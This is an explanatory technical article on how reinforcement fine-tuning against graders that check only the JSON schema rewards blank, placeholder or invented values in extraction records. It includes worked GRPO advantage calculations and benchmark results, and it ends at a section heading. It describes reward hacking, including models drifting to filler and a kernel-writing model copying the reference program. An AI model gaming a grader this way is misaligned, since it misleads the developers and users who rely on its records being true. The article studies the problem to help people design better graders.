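# Graders that check only the schema: why structured-output training can reward empty and placeholder values

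## What does a schema-only grader check, and where is it used?

Structured output is text that a language model writes in a fixed form so that another program can read it. The form is usually JSON, which pairs keys with values. In a typical task, the model reads an invoice and returns a record that an accounting system can load, with the vendor in one field and the amount in another. Developers describe the record they want in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying which keys a record must have and the type and format of each value.

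Reinforcement fine-tuning can reduce the mistakes models make when extracting data into JSON. The model samples several answers to each prompt, a grader (a program or sometimes a second model) gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the grader tests. Some graders for extraction tasks are schema-only, meaning they test only whether the answer parses as JSON and satisfies the schema. They give full marks to any record with the right keys and types, even when every value is blank, copied or invented.

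### A grader for invoices

Daily Dose of DS's *Training an LLM to Generate Reliable Structured Output*, a tutorial from a data-science newsletter, contains a schema-only grader short enough to examine whole. The task is to pull four fields out of short invoice texts, such as "Bill from Acme Corp, dated 2024-03-15, total $1,250.00 USD". The schema requires the keys `vendor`, `date`, `amount` and `currency`. The amount must be a number, the other three values must be strings, and no further keys may appear. In condensed form the grader does this:

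```python
def grade(answer):
    try:
        record = json.loads(answer)
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0      # does not parse
    if validator.is_valid(record):
        return 1.0      # satisfies the schema
    return 0.5          # parses, but breaks the schema
```

Four possible answers to the Acme prompt earn these rewards:

| Answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The correct record, with "Here is the record:" in front | 0 | The extra words break the parse |
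| `{"vendor": "Acme Corp", "date": "2024-03-15", "amount": "1250.00", "currency": "USD"}` | 0.5 | The amount is a string |
| `{"vendor": "Acme Corp", "date": "2024-03-15", "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "USD"}` | 1 | Keys and types are right |
| `{"vendor": "", "date": "", "amount": 0, "currency": ""}` | 1 | Keys and types are right |

The blank record scores 1 because an empty string is a valid string and zero is a valid number. That is twice the score of the second answer, whose only error is a pair of quotation marks.

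The function takes only the model's answer, not the invoice text, so a given answer earns the same reward on every prompt. The Acme record would also earn 1 on another of the tutorial's 200 training prompts, which concerns a bill from TechSupplies Inc for 340 euros. A model that had memorised a single valid record could earn the full reward on all 200. The training library does pass the dataset row to the reward function along with the answer, so a developer could store the correct values in the row and compare the answer with them, but the tutorial's wrapper ignores the row.

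Daily Dose of DS explains that without the middle score of 0.5, valid JSON with a wrong type would score the same as garbage, and the model would get no credit for progress. Giving partial credit is generally sound, but every step of this scale measures only form, so a model can go from 0 to 1 without getting any value right.

### What the schema keywords test

The invoice schema uses the JSON Schema keywords `type`, `required` and `additionalProperties`. JSON Schema has many more, and a developer who notices blank records will probably try some of them before rewriting the grader. The table shows what a validator, the program that compares a record with a schema, checks for each common keyword.

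| Keyword | What the validator tests | A wrong answer that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The value is a string, number, boolean, array, object or null | An empty string for the vendor |
| `required` | Each listed key is present | Any value of the right type under that key |
| `enum` | The value equals one item on a fixed list | "EUR" on a dollar invoice |
| `minLength` | The string has at least so many characters | "N/A", or a single space if the minimum is 1 |
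| `pattern` | The string matches a regular expression | "1900-01-01" for the date |
| `format` | The string has the form of a date, an email address and so on, if checking is on | "banana" for the date, if checking is off |
| `additionalProperties` | When set to false, the record has no keys beyond those the schema names | Any record with only the expected keys |

The `required` keyword means only that a key must exist. Its value may be an empty string, or null where the schema allows null. A key that the schema describes but does not list under `required` may be missing. An example schema in a Microsoft (2026) post on fine-tuning practice describes the fields `capital` and `population` but has no `required` list, so an empty object satisfies it under the rules of JSON Schema alone.

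Problems with `format` are harder to notice because they cause no error. The 2020-12 version of the JSON Schema standard treats the keyword by default as an annotation, which a validator may report without enforcing. The Python library jsonschema, which the invoice grader uses, checks formats only if the caller passes it a format checker, which the invoice grader does not do. Even with `"format": "date"` added to the invoice schema, "banana" would therefore still earn full marks as a date. Developers can turn on format checking or write a `pattern` instead. However, a pattern can match any part of the string unless the developer anchors it at both ends, so an unanchored date pattern accepts "unknown (0000-00-00)".

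`enum` is the strongest of these keywords where a field has few possible values. In a worked example, OpenAI trains a model to answer security questionnaires with a `compliant` field that should hold "yes", "no" or "needs review". The example's schema requires only a string. An `enum` would restrict the field to the three permitted answers, but a model that wrote "yes" every time would still satisfy it. OpenAI's grader avoids this problem by comparing the field with a reference answer, the known correct value for that question.

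A tighter schema lets fewer records pass, but a schema shared by all prompts cannot identify which record matches a particular invoice. A developer could solve this by writing a separate schema for each invoice and fixing the right values with the keyword `const`, but that would amount to supplying reference answers.

Developers who only want valid records may not need training. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token (a word or part of one) that would break the schema at each step, and the model chooses among the rest. A completed answer therefore always matches the schema, although an answer cut off by the length limit is still broken JSON. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature works this way. Microsoft advises customers with formatting problems to use structured outputs, better prompts or supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than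 reinforcement learning. Constrained decoding enforces only what the schema specifies, so if the schema allows any number for `amount`, the model can still write 0.

### Sample, grade, update

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes training as a cycle of "sample, grade, update". The invoice run trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they could differ, and the grader scored each one. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model answered the next prompt.

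"Better-scoring" here means scoring better than the other answers to the same prompt. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, computes a group advantage for each answer. This is the answer's reward minus the average for its group of answers, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four answers score 1, all four advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on what the model learns about the task.

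OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises against reinforcement fine-tuning when a model already scores the minimum or the maximum on the task. With constrained decoding and a schema-only grader, every completed answer earns the maximum score of 1. The grader can therefore change only a model that sometimes writes invalid output. One such model, Qwen3-8B, satisfied the schema in 62% of its answers to 50 held-out prompts before training and 82% after. The reward pushed the model towards valid records, but a true record earned no more than an equally valid blank one.

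Training with a schema-only grader can lead to reward hacking, which OpenAI defines as a model finding a shortcut that earns high scores without real skill. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. If a blank record appears among the samples and scores above the average of its group, the update makes blank records more likely, whatever produced the first one.

The usual warning signs of reward hacking depend on a second judgment of quality. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers to suspect reward hacking when average rewards on the training and validation data diverge widely. With a schema-only grader, they may not diverge at all, because the same function scores both sets and a blank record earns 1 on either. Microsoft elsewhere gives a sign that is more useful here, which is that scores rise while the visible quality of the output falls, but someone has to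 read the records to notice it.

### Graders on the hosted services

Several companies have sold reinforcement fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader and the company runs the training loop. OpenAI's *Graders* lists the most types of grader. A string check compares part of the answer with a reference text and returns 0 or 1. A text-similarity grader scores how close the two are, which allows for misspellings. A model judge is a second language model that reads the answer, usually with a reference answer and a marking scheme in its prompt, and returns a number. A Python grader runs the customer's own code. A combined grader uses a formula to merge the scores of several others. In OpenAI's example of a combined grader, the answer is a record with a name and an email address. The name earns partial credit for similarity, the email must match exactly, and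 the reward is the average of the two scores, so a record with the wrong email can't score above 0.5.

In that example, the grader compares each field with a known value. The questionnaire example takes the same approach. Structured Outputs enforces the answer's form with a strict schema, and the grader scores only content. Half the score comes from a string check of `compliant` and half from a model judge's assessment of the explanation.

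The Python grader is well suited to a schema-only check. OpenAI requires a function that takes the model's output and the dataset row and returns a number, but the function doesn't have to use the row. The code runs without network access and can import only a fixed list of packages. One of these is jsonschema, the validator library that the invoice grader uses, so a customer could move the invoice grader to OpenAI's platform by changing a few lines. The list also includes rapidfuzz, which measures the similarity of strings, and deepdiff, which finds differences between nested records. Comparing values requires one more import and a correct record for each prompt, which takes more work to supply.

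Microsoft's service offers nearly the same options, including the same version of jsonschema. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, customers write the grader as a function on Lambda, AWS's system for running small pieces of code, or choose a model as judge. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists ready-made templates for these functions, including one that checks mathematical reasoning against known answers and another for "Format validation and constraint checking". The second template makes it easy to start by checking form, though customers can add any check to it, and the data AWS passes to the function can include a reference answer. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, had a comparable product. In June 2026, its *Evaluators* listed format validation, such as checking for valid JSON, among the rule-based graders it recommended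 starting with.

Much of this market closed or narrowed during 2026. On 7 May, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it restricted new jobs to customers who had run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner, because the platform supported it only on o4-mini, and the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October.

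As of June 2026, Microsoft let customers use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, and let invited customers use it on GPT-5. It planned to retire the o4-mini base model on 16 October 2026, but to let existing customers keep training it until at least 16 April 2027. Amazon's service appears to be the most open of the four. As of August 2026, Amazon Bedrock still offered reinforcement fine-tuning with custom code or a model judge as the grader, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS also provides reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight models through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

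According to Fireworks AI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (removed)*, the managed service no longer accepts new jobs, unfinished jobs have failed, and the company has also removed its evaluators. Customers now use its Training API. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* describes this as a way to run their own training loop in Python while Fireworks supplies the hardware and keeps the sampling and training copies of the model in sync. The invoice tutorial already works this way. Such a platform has no preset graders, and the reward is whatever number the customer's function returns. Schema-only graders don't depend on managed services, so they will remain in use after those services close.

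### Why customers write graders that check only structure

Providers' documentation and a tutorial are evidence that schema-only graders are easy to build, but they don't show how many training jobs use one. The largest attraction of these graders is that they need no labelled answers. To produce a reference answer for an invoice, somebody has to read the invoice and type out the correct record, and a training set needs hundreds of these answers. Daily Dose of DS presents the absence of labels as a main advantage, because the dataset is just the prompts that a company would send in production. In June 2026, Fireworks AI's *Basics* similarly recommended reinforcement fine-tuning to customers who have prompts but lack ideal answers, and named data extraction and schema compliance among the uses.

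Schema checks are also fast. Even the small invoice run needed 800 gradings, four for each of 200 prompts. A validator finishes those almost at once, whereas a model judge would need 800 calls to another model, each adding cost and delay. Fireworks AI warned customers that slow evaluators directly raise the time and cost of training. Microsoft tells customers to default to deterministic graders, which it calls "faster, cheaper, and more reproducible" than model judges, and to use the simplest grader that works. A schema check is simple and deterministic, but it may not work well enough to meet that last condition.

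The third attraction of a schema-only grader is that it appears objective. A validator returns the same result for the same record every time, and reviewers can't disagree about whether a key is present. But a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Microsoft recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for structured data extraction because correctness there is unambiguous and a program can score it. That correctness depends on the values, such as whether the invoice total is 1,250 dollars, and a schema-only grader doesn't check whether the values are right. The invoice tutorial introduces its method with DeepSeek's success in training a model against a function that checked whether answers were right, but then supplies a function that checks whether answers are well formed.

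For some outputs, being well formed is most of what matters. OpenAI counts meeting an explicit schema as a measure of success for code, queries and infrastructure templates, alongside compiling and passing tests. A configuration file that breaks its schema is useless, so checking the schema is a meaningful test. An extracted record also has to match its source document, and it can satisfy the schema while containing false values. For extraction, OpenAI recommends scores that compare the extracted information with the ground truth, such as fuzzy text matching or numeric accuracy.

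Providers have known about this weakness. On the same page where it recommended starting with rule-based graders, Fireworks warned that a model trained only on JSON validity might return valid JSON with the wrong content. It also gave a better version of the grader, which checks the format first and then calls a function named `evaluate_content` to check the content. Fireworks left the body of that function for the customer to write.

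## Which wrong values does a valid schema let through, and how common are they?

Some of the wrong values that a schema-only grader rewards are misreadings, where the model takes the wrong value from the document, such as an invoice's due date instead of its issue date. Others are filler, which satisfies the schema without reporting what the document says. Misreadings should become rarer as models get better at reading documents, but a better model can produce filler just as easily because filler requires no reading.

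### Kinds of filler

The simplest filler is a blank, such as an empty string for the vendor. Null is another blank, but it passes only where the schema allows it, and the invoice schema does not. Placeholder words such as "N/A" and "unknown" also fill a field without giving a real value.

Type defaults are the values programmers conventionally give to an unset field: 0 for a number, false for a boolean and 1970-01-01 for a date (the day from which Unix systems count time). The nearest equivalent in an `enum` field is the first option. If the currency field offered "EUR", "USD" and "GBP" in that order, a model could write "EUR" on every invoice and sometimes be right. Defaults are harder to spot than blanks because a few invoices do total zero.

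A model can also copy text from its prompt. The vendor field accepts any string, so it could hold the entire invoice text or the schema's description of the field. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark with 1,777 document images and 20 models, lists "schema echo", where the model returns the schema's structure instead of extracted values, among the typical failures of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Repeating the whole invoice schema would fail validation because `properties` is not a permitted key, but descriptions copied into the right string fields would pass.

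Plausible inventions are the hardest to catch when records are checked one at a time. A record that bills 480 dollars from "Northgate Supplies" on 11 February 2024 looks fine until someone compares it with the Acme invoice. In a constant record, which the model returns for every invoice, each value may even be correct for one invoice in the set. The repetition is visible only when records from different invoices are compared, and a validator checks each record separately.

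Developers can tighten the schema against most kinds of filler, but a close variant usually still passes.

| Kind of filler | Example for the Acme invoice | Schema change that stops it | Nearest variant that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | `null` for the vendor, if the schema allows it | Allow only strings | `""` |
| Blank string | `""` for the vendor | `minLength` of 1 | `"N/A"` |
| Default number | `0` for the amount | `exclusiveMinimum` of 0 | `0.01` |
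| Default date | `"1970-01-01"` | A `pattern` that accepts only years from 2000 on | `"2000-01-01"` |
| First `enum` option | `"EUR"` for the currency | None that still accepts real euro invoices | `"EUR"` |
| Text copied from the invoice | The whole invoice text as the vendor | `maxLength` of 30 | `"Bill from Acme Corp"` |
| Text copied from the schema | `"Name of the issuing company"` as the vendor | `not` with that exact text | `"Issuing company"` |
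| Plausible invention | `"Northgate Supplies"` as the vendor | `enum` of known vendors | Another vendor on the list |
| Constant record | The TechSupplies record | `not` with that exact record | The same record with one cent added |

Some of these changes also reject correct answers. A minimum length of four characters would reject "N/A", but also "IBM". Forbidding the TechSupplies record would make the correct answer to the TechSupplies invoice invalid.

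Constrained decoding can't always enforce the tighter schema either. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide lists `pattern` and `format` among the supported string keywords, but not `minLength`. It lists all three as unsupported for fine-tuned models, along with `maxLength`, `minimum` and `maximum`. A strict schema that uses an unsupported keyword returns an error. A developer who trains a model on OpenAI's platform can still put these keywords in the grader's copy of the schema and check outputs against it with an ordinary validator.

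### When the document has no answer

Suppose an invoice reads only "Bill from Acme Corp, total $1,250.00 USD", but the schema requires a non-null date. When the field accepts any string, the model can write "not stated", which a person would recognise as a gap. If the developer adds a date pattern to block such placeholders, only dates pass, so the model has to make one up, and a reader can no longer see that the date was missing.

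Numbers and booleans have this problem because neither type has a value for "not stated". An `enum` has it too, unless the developer adds an option such as "unknown". The invoice grader also penalises the honest answer. A record with null for the missing date breaks the schema and scores 0.5, while a record with an invented date scores 1.

With constrained decoding, the model cannot break the schema. OpenAI makes developers list every field as required, and the model returns a value for each one. A field can be null only if its type allows null as well as, say, a string. OpenAI's guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is completely unrelated to the schema. It suggests prompting the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. This works only if the schema accepts those answers, and a field with a date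 pattern would reject both.

*Structured output generating meaningless data*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a possible case of forced invention. The developers generated a schema for invoice data and told GPT-5.2 to leave all fields at their default values if it could not extract anything meaningful. When they gave it empty or meaningless input, the model filled in the record with fabricated values, including 1970 and, in a field with the format `email`, text that was not an email address.

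This is weak evidence. The developers saw the problem in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, and could not reproduce it when they ran the same test through the API. A reply in the thread also pointed out that the 1970 value arguably followed their instruction to use defaults, though that doesn't explain the malformed email address.

The same reply suggested that the format commits the model to starting the record before it can report a problem with the input, and that each completed field makes the model more likely to complete another. It proposed using `anyOf`, a keyword that lets a value match any one of several schemas, so that the model could return either the invoice or `insufficient_info`. OpenAI does not allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so the choice would have to sit inside an outer object.

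### How often valid records are wrong

A way out helps only if the model takes it. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, built a benchmark called OrderBench in which the schema always offered one. Four open-weight models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON records for a menu of seven items. Each record had a status field, which could accept the order, ask the customer for clarification or reject the order on safety grounds. Li ran every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. With enforcement, every record was valid:

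| Model | Schema-valid | Correct order | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An order counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, so a record that left out a default size counted as wrong. The last column is harder to dispute because it counts only orders that the model accepted and the restaurant should not have carried out, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. When customers asked for something that was not on the menu, the four models together accepted 52% of the orders, although the schema allowed them to ask for clarification. For example, Qwen3 accepted a burger with pineapple, which the menu did not offer as an addition. A check against the order text alone would have missed this error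 because the customer had asked for pineapple.

None of these models, or the models in the benchmarks below, is known to have been trained with a schema-only grader. Their errors are a baseline set of wrong answers that such a grader would reward from the first training step.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement, testing 21 models on text, image and audio records. The text records pair Wikipedia passages with questions that need facts from more than one passage. The image records come from scanned and digital PDFs, and the audio records come from meetings. All models received the images and audio as transcripts, so the scores reflect extraction rather than image or speech recognition. Each prompt included a question and a schema, and the researchers compared each value in the answer with a checked reference answer. The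 table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each source.

| Source | Records | Highest value accuracy | Schema pass rate of the same model | Highest share of fully correct records, any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Images | 209 | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Audio | 115 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | 0.9% or less |

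Value accuracy here counts invalid answers as zero, so part of each shortfall comes from broken structure. That part is very small for GPT-5.4, because 99.97% of its text answers satisfied the schema. Its value accuracy was 82.5%, and 48.6% of its records were fully correct. A schema-only grader would have given full marks to almost all of its answers, even though about half had at least one value that did not match the reference.

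Some of those mismatches are not real errors. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and so does a list with the right items in the wrong order. One of the sample schemas has a free-text `reasoning` field, which two correct answers would rarely word the same way. On audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% when Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, about twice its exact-match score of 23.7%. The exact-match score is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model got the facts right.

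Other mismatches are plainly mistakes. In one meeting record, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". In another record, a model changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", although the source did not support "American". The benchmark's makers work for JigsawStack, whose own extraction model was among the 21, but it came sixth overall.

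The text results suggest that strong models get most values right, but even a low error rate per value leaves many records with at least one error. If a model gets each field right 92% of the time and the errors are independent, it fills all four invoice fields correctly in 0.92⁴, or 72%, of records. With eight fields, it gets only 51% of records fully right.

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*. They ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on five business tasks through six Python setups. In the extraction task, which used synthetic invoices and complaints, 642 of 1,194 schema-valid records (54%) scored below 0.99 out of 1 on an automated comparison with the known values. But a single wrong field could put a record below that threshold. In the two setups where every extraction record was valid, the average score was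 0.92, so most records below the threshold were probably still mostly right.

The rate depends heavily on the task. For questions about company policy, which required an answer with supporting quotations, 370 of 609 valid records (61%) fell below the threshold. For report summaries, only 9 of 737 did. Shapiro and colleagues describe the low-scoring records as candidates for error because no person had yet reviewed them.

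*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 longer PDFs, ranging from résumés to company filings. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid records, and 72.9% of the fields in those records were correct. The overall pass rate was 4.6%, but it is a poor measure of wrong values in valid records, because it counts every field of an invalid record as a failure and 84% of the fields belonged to a financial schema that no model completed.

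In the more relevant case of sports results, 90% of records were valid but the pass rate was only 12.5%. This gap overstates the number of wrong values, because the scoring penalises structural differences in nested lists of athletes even when most values are right.

All of these benchmarks tested models from mid-2026 or earlier, some of them small, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The benchmarks also use different tasks and define correctness differently, so averaging their error rates would be meaningless.

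### Does enforcing the schema change the values?

Enforcing a schema can remove malformed answers, but it can also hide wrong ones. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared the two effects in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The tasks were short puzzles with known answers, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the decoder enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

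| Measure | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer, even in broken JSON | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in usable JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The validity rate rose by 38.5 percentage points, but the share of correct answers that software could use barely changed. Failures shifted from broken JSON to valid records with wrong answers. A program can reject broken JSON and try again, but a valid record with a wrong answer passes the schema check.

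Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. The enforced schema left the model no room to work through the sum before answering, which probably explains much of the drop. But one of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with enforcement.

Ray also ran a test closer to extraction. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every entry was valid with or without schema enforcement, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Of the 104 incorrect entries produced with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

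The model probably didn't misread the requests, because it usually got the duration right without enforcement. The wrong durations are closer to filler, because something other than the request determined the number. So filler can arise even when it isn't rewarded.

Enforcing the schema seems to matter less for larger models, though the evidence is mixed. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three commercial models on the audio records, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In Li's restaurant test, the change in correct orders was too small to distinguish from chance for three of the four models, and the other model went from 0% to 2% correct.

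Ferguson and colleagues found that schema enforcement reduced the share of valid records from 51% to 37%, mainly because providers refused some complicated schemas. For loan agreements, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 80.8% to 83.1%.

Instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models with five combinations of prompt instructions and JSON enforcement. The combinations that were best at producing valid structure, especially in smaller or less reliable models, also increased the number of errors in the values. Part of this increase may come from how errors are counted, because only answers that parse have values to mark wrong, and each field can add an error.

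### How much of the error is filler?

These error rates don't measure how often models write filler, because most of the tests give the model a document that contains the answer. The 995 emails in LLMStructBench are the clearest case. GPT-4o generated complete records, then wrote emails from them, and the researchers removed or corrected the cases where the two disagreed, so every field has a value to find. The benchmark counts a null as a missing value and can distinguish it from a wrong one, but it can't show what a model does when the email leaves out a date.

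Ferguson and colleagues account for that situation in their scoring framework. They count an error as an omission when the reference answer has a value and the model's record leaves the field out, and as a hallucination when the reference is null and the model supplies a value. An invented date on an undated invoice would be a hallucination, but an invented date on a dated invoice would count as an ordinary wrong value, because comparison with the reference answer can't show whether the model misread the date or made it up. The 72.9% accuracy figure for valid records combines all of these errors.

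The closest measurement of invented values comes from an unrelated benchmark with the same name. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents, including scanned forms with many blank boxes. Systems must return null for any field the document leaves unanswered, and they earn credit for each correct null. *ExtractBench* identifies inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on densely filled documents.

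On those documents, the systems' F1 scores, which fall with both wrong and missing values, ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%. The highest score went to a product of LlamaIndex, the company that made the benchmark. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 95.4%. The scores don't give a rate of invented values because they also reflect missed checkboxes, values in the wrong field and, for some systems, documents they failed to process. But even if every error were an invention, the top two systems would have made up only about one value in twenty.

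That limit applies to systems that could return null and get credit for it. The invoice grader offers no such option.

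## Why does training against a schema-only grader favour empty or arbitrary values?

Training against a schema-only grader can make filler more common in two ways. First, every valid record earns 1 whether or not its values match the source, so a model can drift into filler without losing reward. Second, where a blank or a default is more likely to pass the schema than a real value, filler earns slightly more on average, so training pushes the model towards it.

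### Equal credit for true and blank records

Suppose a model writes four answers to the Acme prompt: a true record, a blank record, a record with the amount as a string, and text that does not parse. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.415, which gives these group advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right values | 1 | +0.90 |
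| All values blank | 1 | +0.90 |
| Right values, but the amount is a string | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Unparseable text | 0 | −1.51 |

The update reinforces the blank record and the true one equally. It also makes the third answer less likely, although that answer reports everything on the invoice correctly. If the grader had given the blank record 0, the advantages would have been −0.90 for the blank record, +0.30 for the third answer and +1.51 for the true record.

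*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, under any pass-or-fail reward, a model that varies its answers across all the valid outputs has the same expected reward as a model that always repeats one valid output. A schema-only grader therefore gives the maximum reward to any mixture of true, blank and invented records, as long as they all fit the schema.

Training can shift a model towards the outcomes it already produces most often, even when other outcomes earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability pᵢ, and its reward exceeds the current average by aᵢ, then the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ. When two outcomes have equal above-average rewards, the more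 common one therefore becomes even more common relative to the other.

Suppose that 52% of a model's answers are true records, 10% are blank and 38% are invalid, and that invalid answers earn 0. Under this equation, once training has cut invalid answers to 1%, 96% of answers are true and 3% are blank. If the starting shares of true and blank records are swapped, the model ends with 96% blank and 3% true. Because the grader scores true and blank records equally, training amplifies whichever the model already produced more often. This helps on clear invoices, where the model usually reads the values, and hurts on illegible ones, where it usually leaves them out.

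Sinha and colleagues conclude that this kind of training inevitably collapses onto a few outcomes. They trained a small model with GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, and it ended up visiting mostly one. But the push towards the more common outcome weakens as failures disappear, because a valid record's reward then barely exceeds the average. In the example above, when the invalid share has fallen only from 38% to 18%, blanks have already fallen from 16% to 11% of valid records. A short run may stop long before either kind of record makes up nearly all the valid output.

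### When filler is the safer answer

Training favours empty or arbitrary values when real values are more likely to break the schema. Suppose that full records validate 90% of the time and blank records 99% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for a valid record and 0.5 for an invalid one. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for a full record and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 for a blank one.

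The difference of 0.045 affects training only through groups that contain a failure. Consider a group with two full records and two blank ones. In 79% of such groups, all four are valid and the group has no effect. The only failure is a full record in about 18% of groups and a blank record in 1.6%. The lone failure gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three answers get +0.58 each. Full records are the lone failure 11 times as often as blank ones, even though they contain the information the developer wanted.

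Real values can fail in several ways that filler avoids:

| Source of risk | Real value that fails | Filler that passes | Reward for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping | A vendor called Joe "Red" Smith Ltd, written without backslashes before the inner quotation marks | `""` | 0 |
| Number format | `1,250.00`, because JSON numbers cannot contain commas | `0` | 0 |
| Pattern | `"15 March 2024"`, where the schema requires `2024-03-15` | Any memorised date in the right form | 0.5 |
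| Long string | A full postal address that exceeds `maxLength` | `"N/A"` | 0.5 |
| Token limit | A list of 40 line items that the limit cuts off | `[]` | 0 |

The risk also grows with the number of fields. If each of 20 real values has a 99% chance of passing and the failures are independent, the whole record passes only 82% of the time.

Tightening the schema can therefore strengthen the pull, because each added rule gives real values another way to fail.

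### Fields the model cannot extract

Training should favour empty or arbitrary values most where the model rarely produces a valid real value. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar situation in using GRPO to train models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward depended on whether a kernel gave correct results and how fast it ran. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own kernel.

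Baronio and colleagues explain that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too difficult for the model. If every genuine attempt fails, the shortcut is probably the only answer with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforces it disproportionately.

The invoice grader's scores show how this happens. Suppose the model attempts real values in three answers and writes the amount as a string each time, while its fourth answer is blank:

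| Group | Rewards | Blank record's lead over the mean | Blank record's group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes succeeds | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | +0.90 |
| Only the blank record passes | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 | +1.73 |

The blank record beats the mean by the same amount in both groups, but its advantage nearly doubles in the second because the other rewards are identical, which makes the standard deviation smaller. When one answer in a group of *G* succeeds and the rest all get the same lower reward, the successful answer always gets an advantage of √(G − 1), however small its lead. *Kevin* uses groups of 16, which gives an advantage of 3.87.

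*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this division as a bias in GRPO because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, which would make the blank record's advantage 0.375 in both groups.

In extraction, the difficulty often lies in one field, such as a bank account number that must match a long pattern. One invalid value keeps the whole record from earning the full reward of 1, but a record with three correct values and an invented account number that matches the pattern can earn it. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, so the update reinforces the invented number along with the correct values. Such partly filled records seem more likely than blank ones, because blanking fields the model already handles well would do little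 to make the record valid.

*Kevin* also contains evidence that models avoid risky answers. In one version of the training, many kernels needed only a small fix to work but scored 0, which discouraged the model from writing others like them. The model also wrote correct but slow kernels instead of attempting riskier optimisations.

These are observations from one project, not a controlled test of how much normalisation contributed. The hacking also continued after the move to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, and Baronio and colleagues had to add stricter checks. The small model copied kernels in place of work it couldn't do, whereas current models can extract most invoice fields, so the argument applies mainly to the fields they can't extract.

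### Shorter answers can get larger updates

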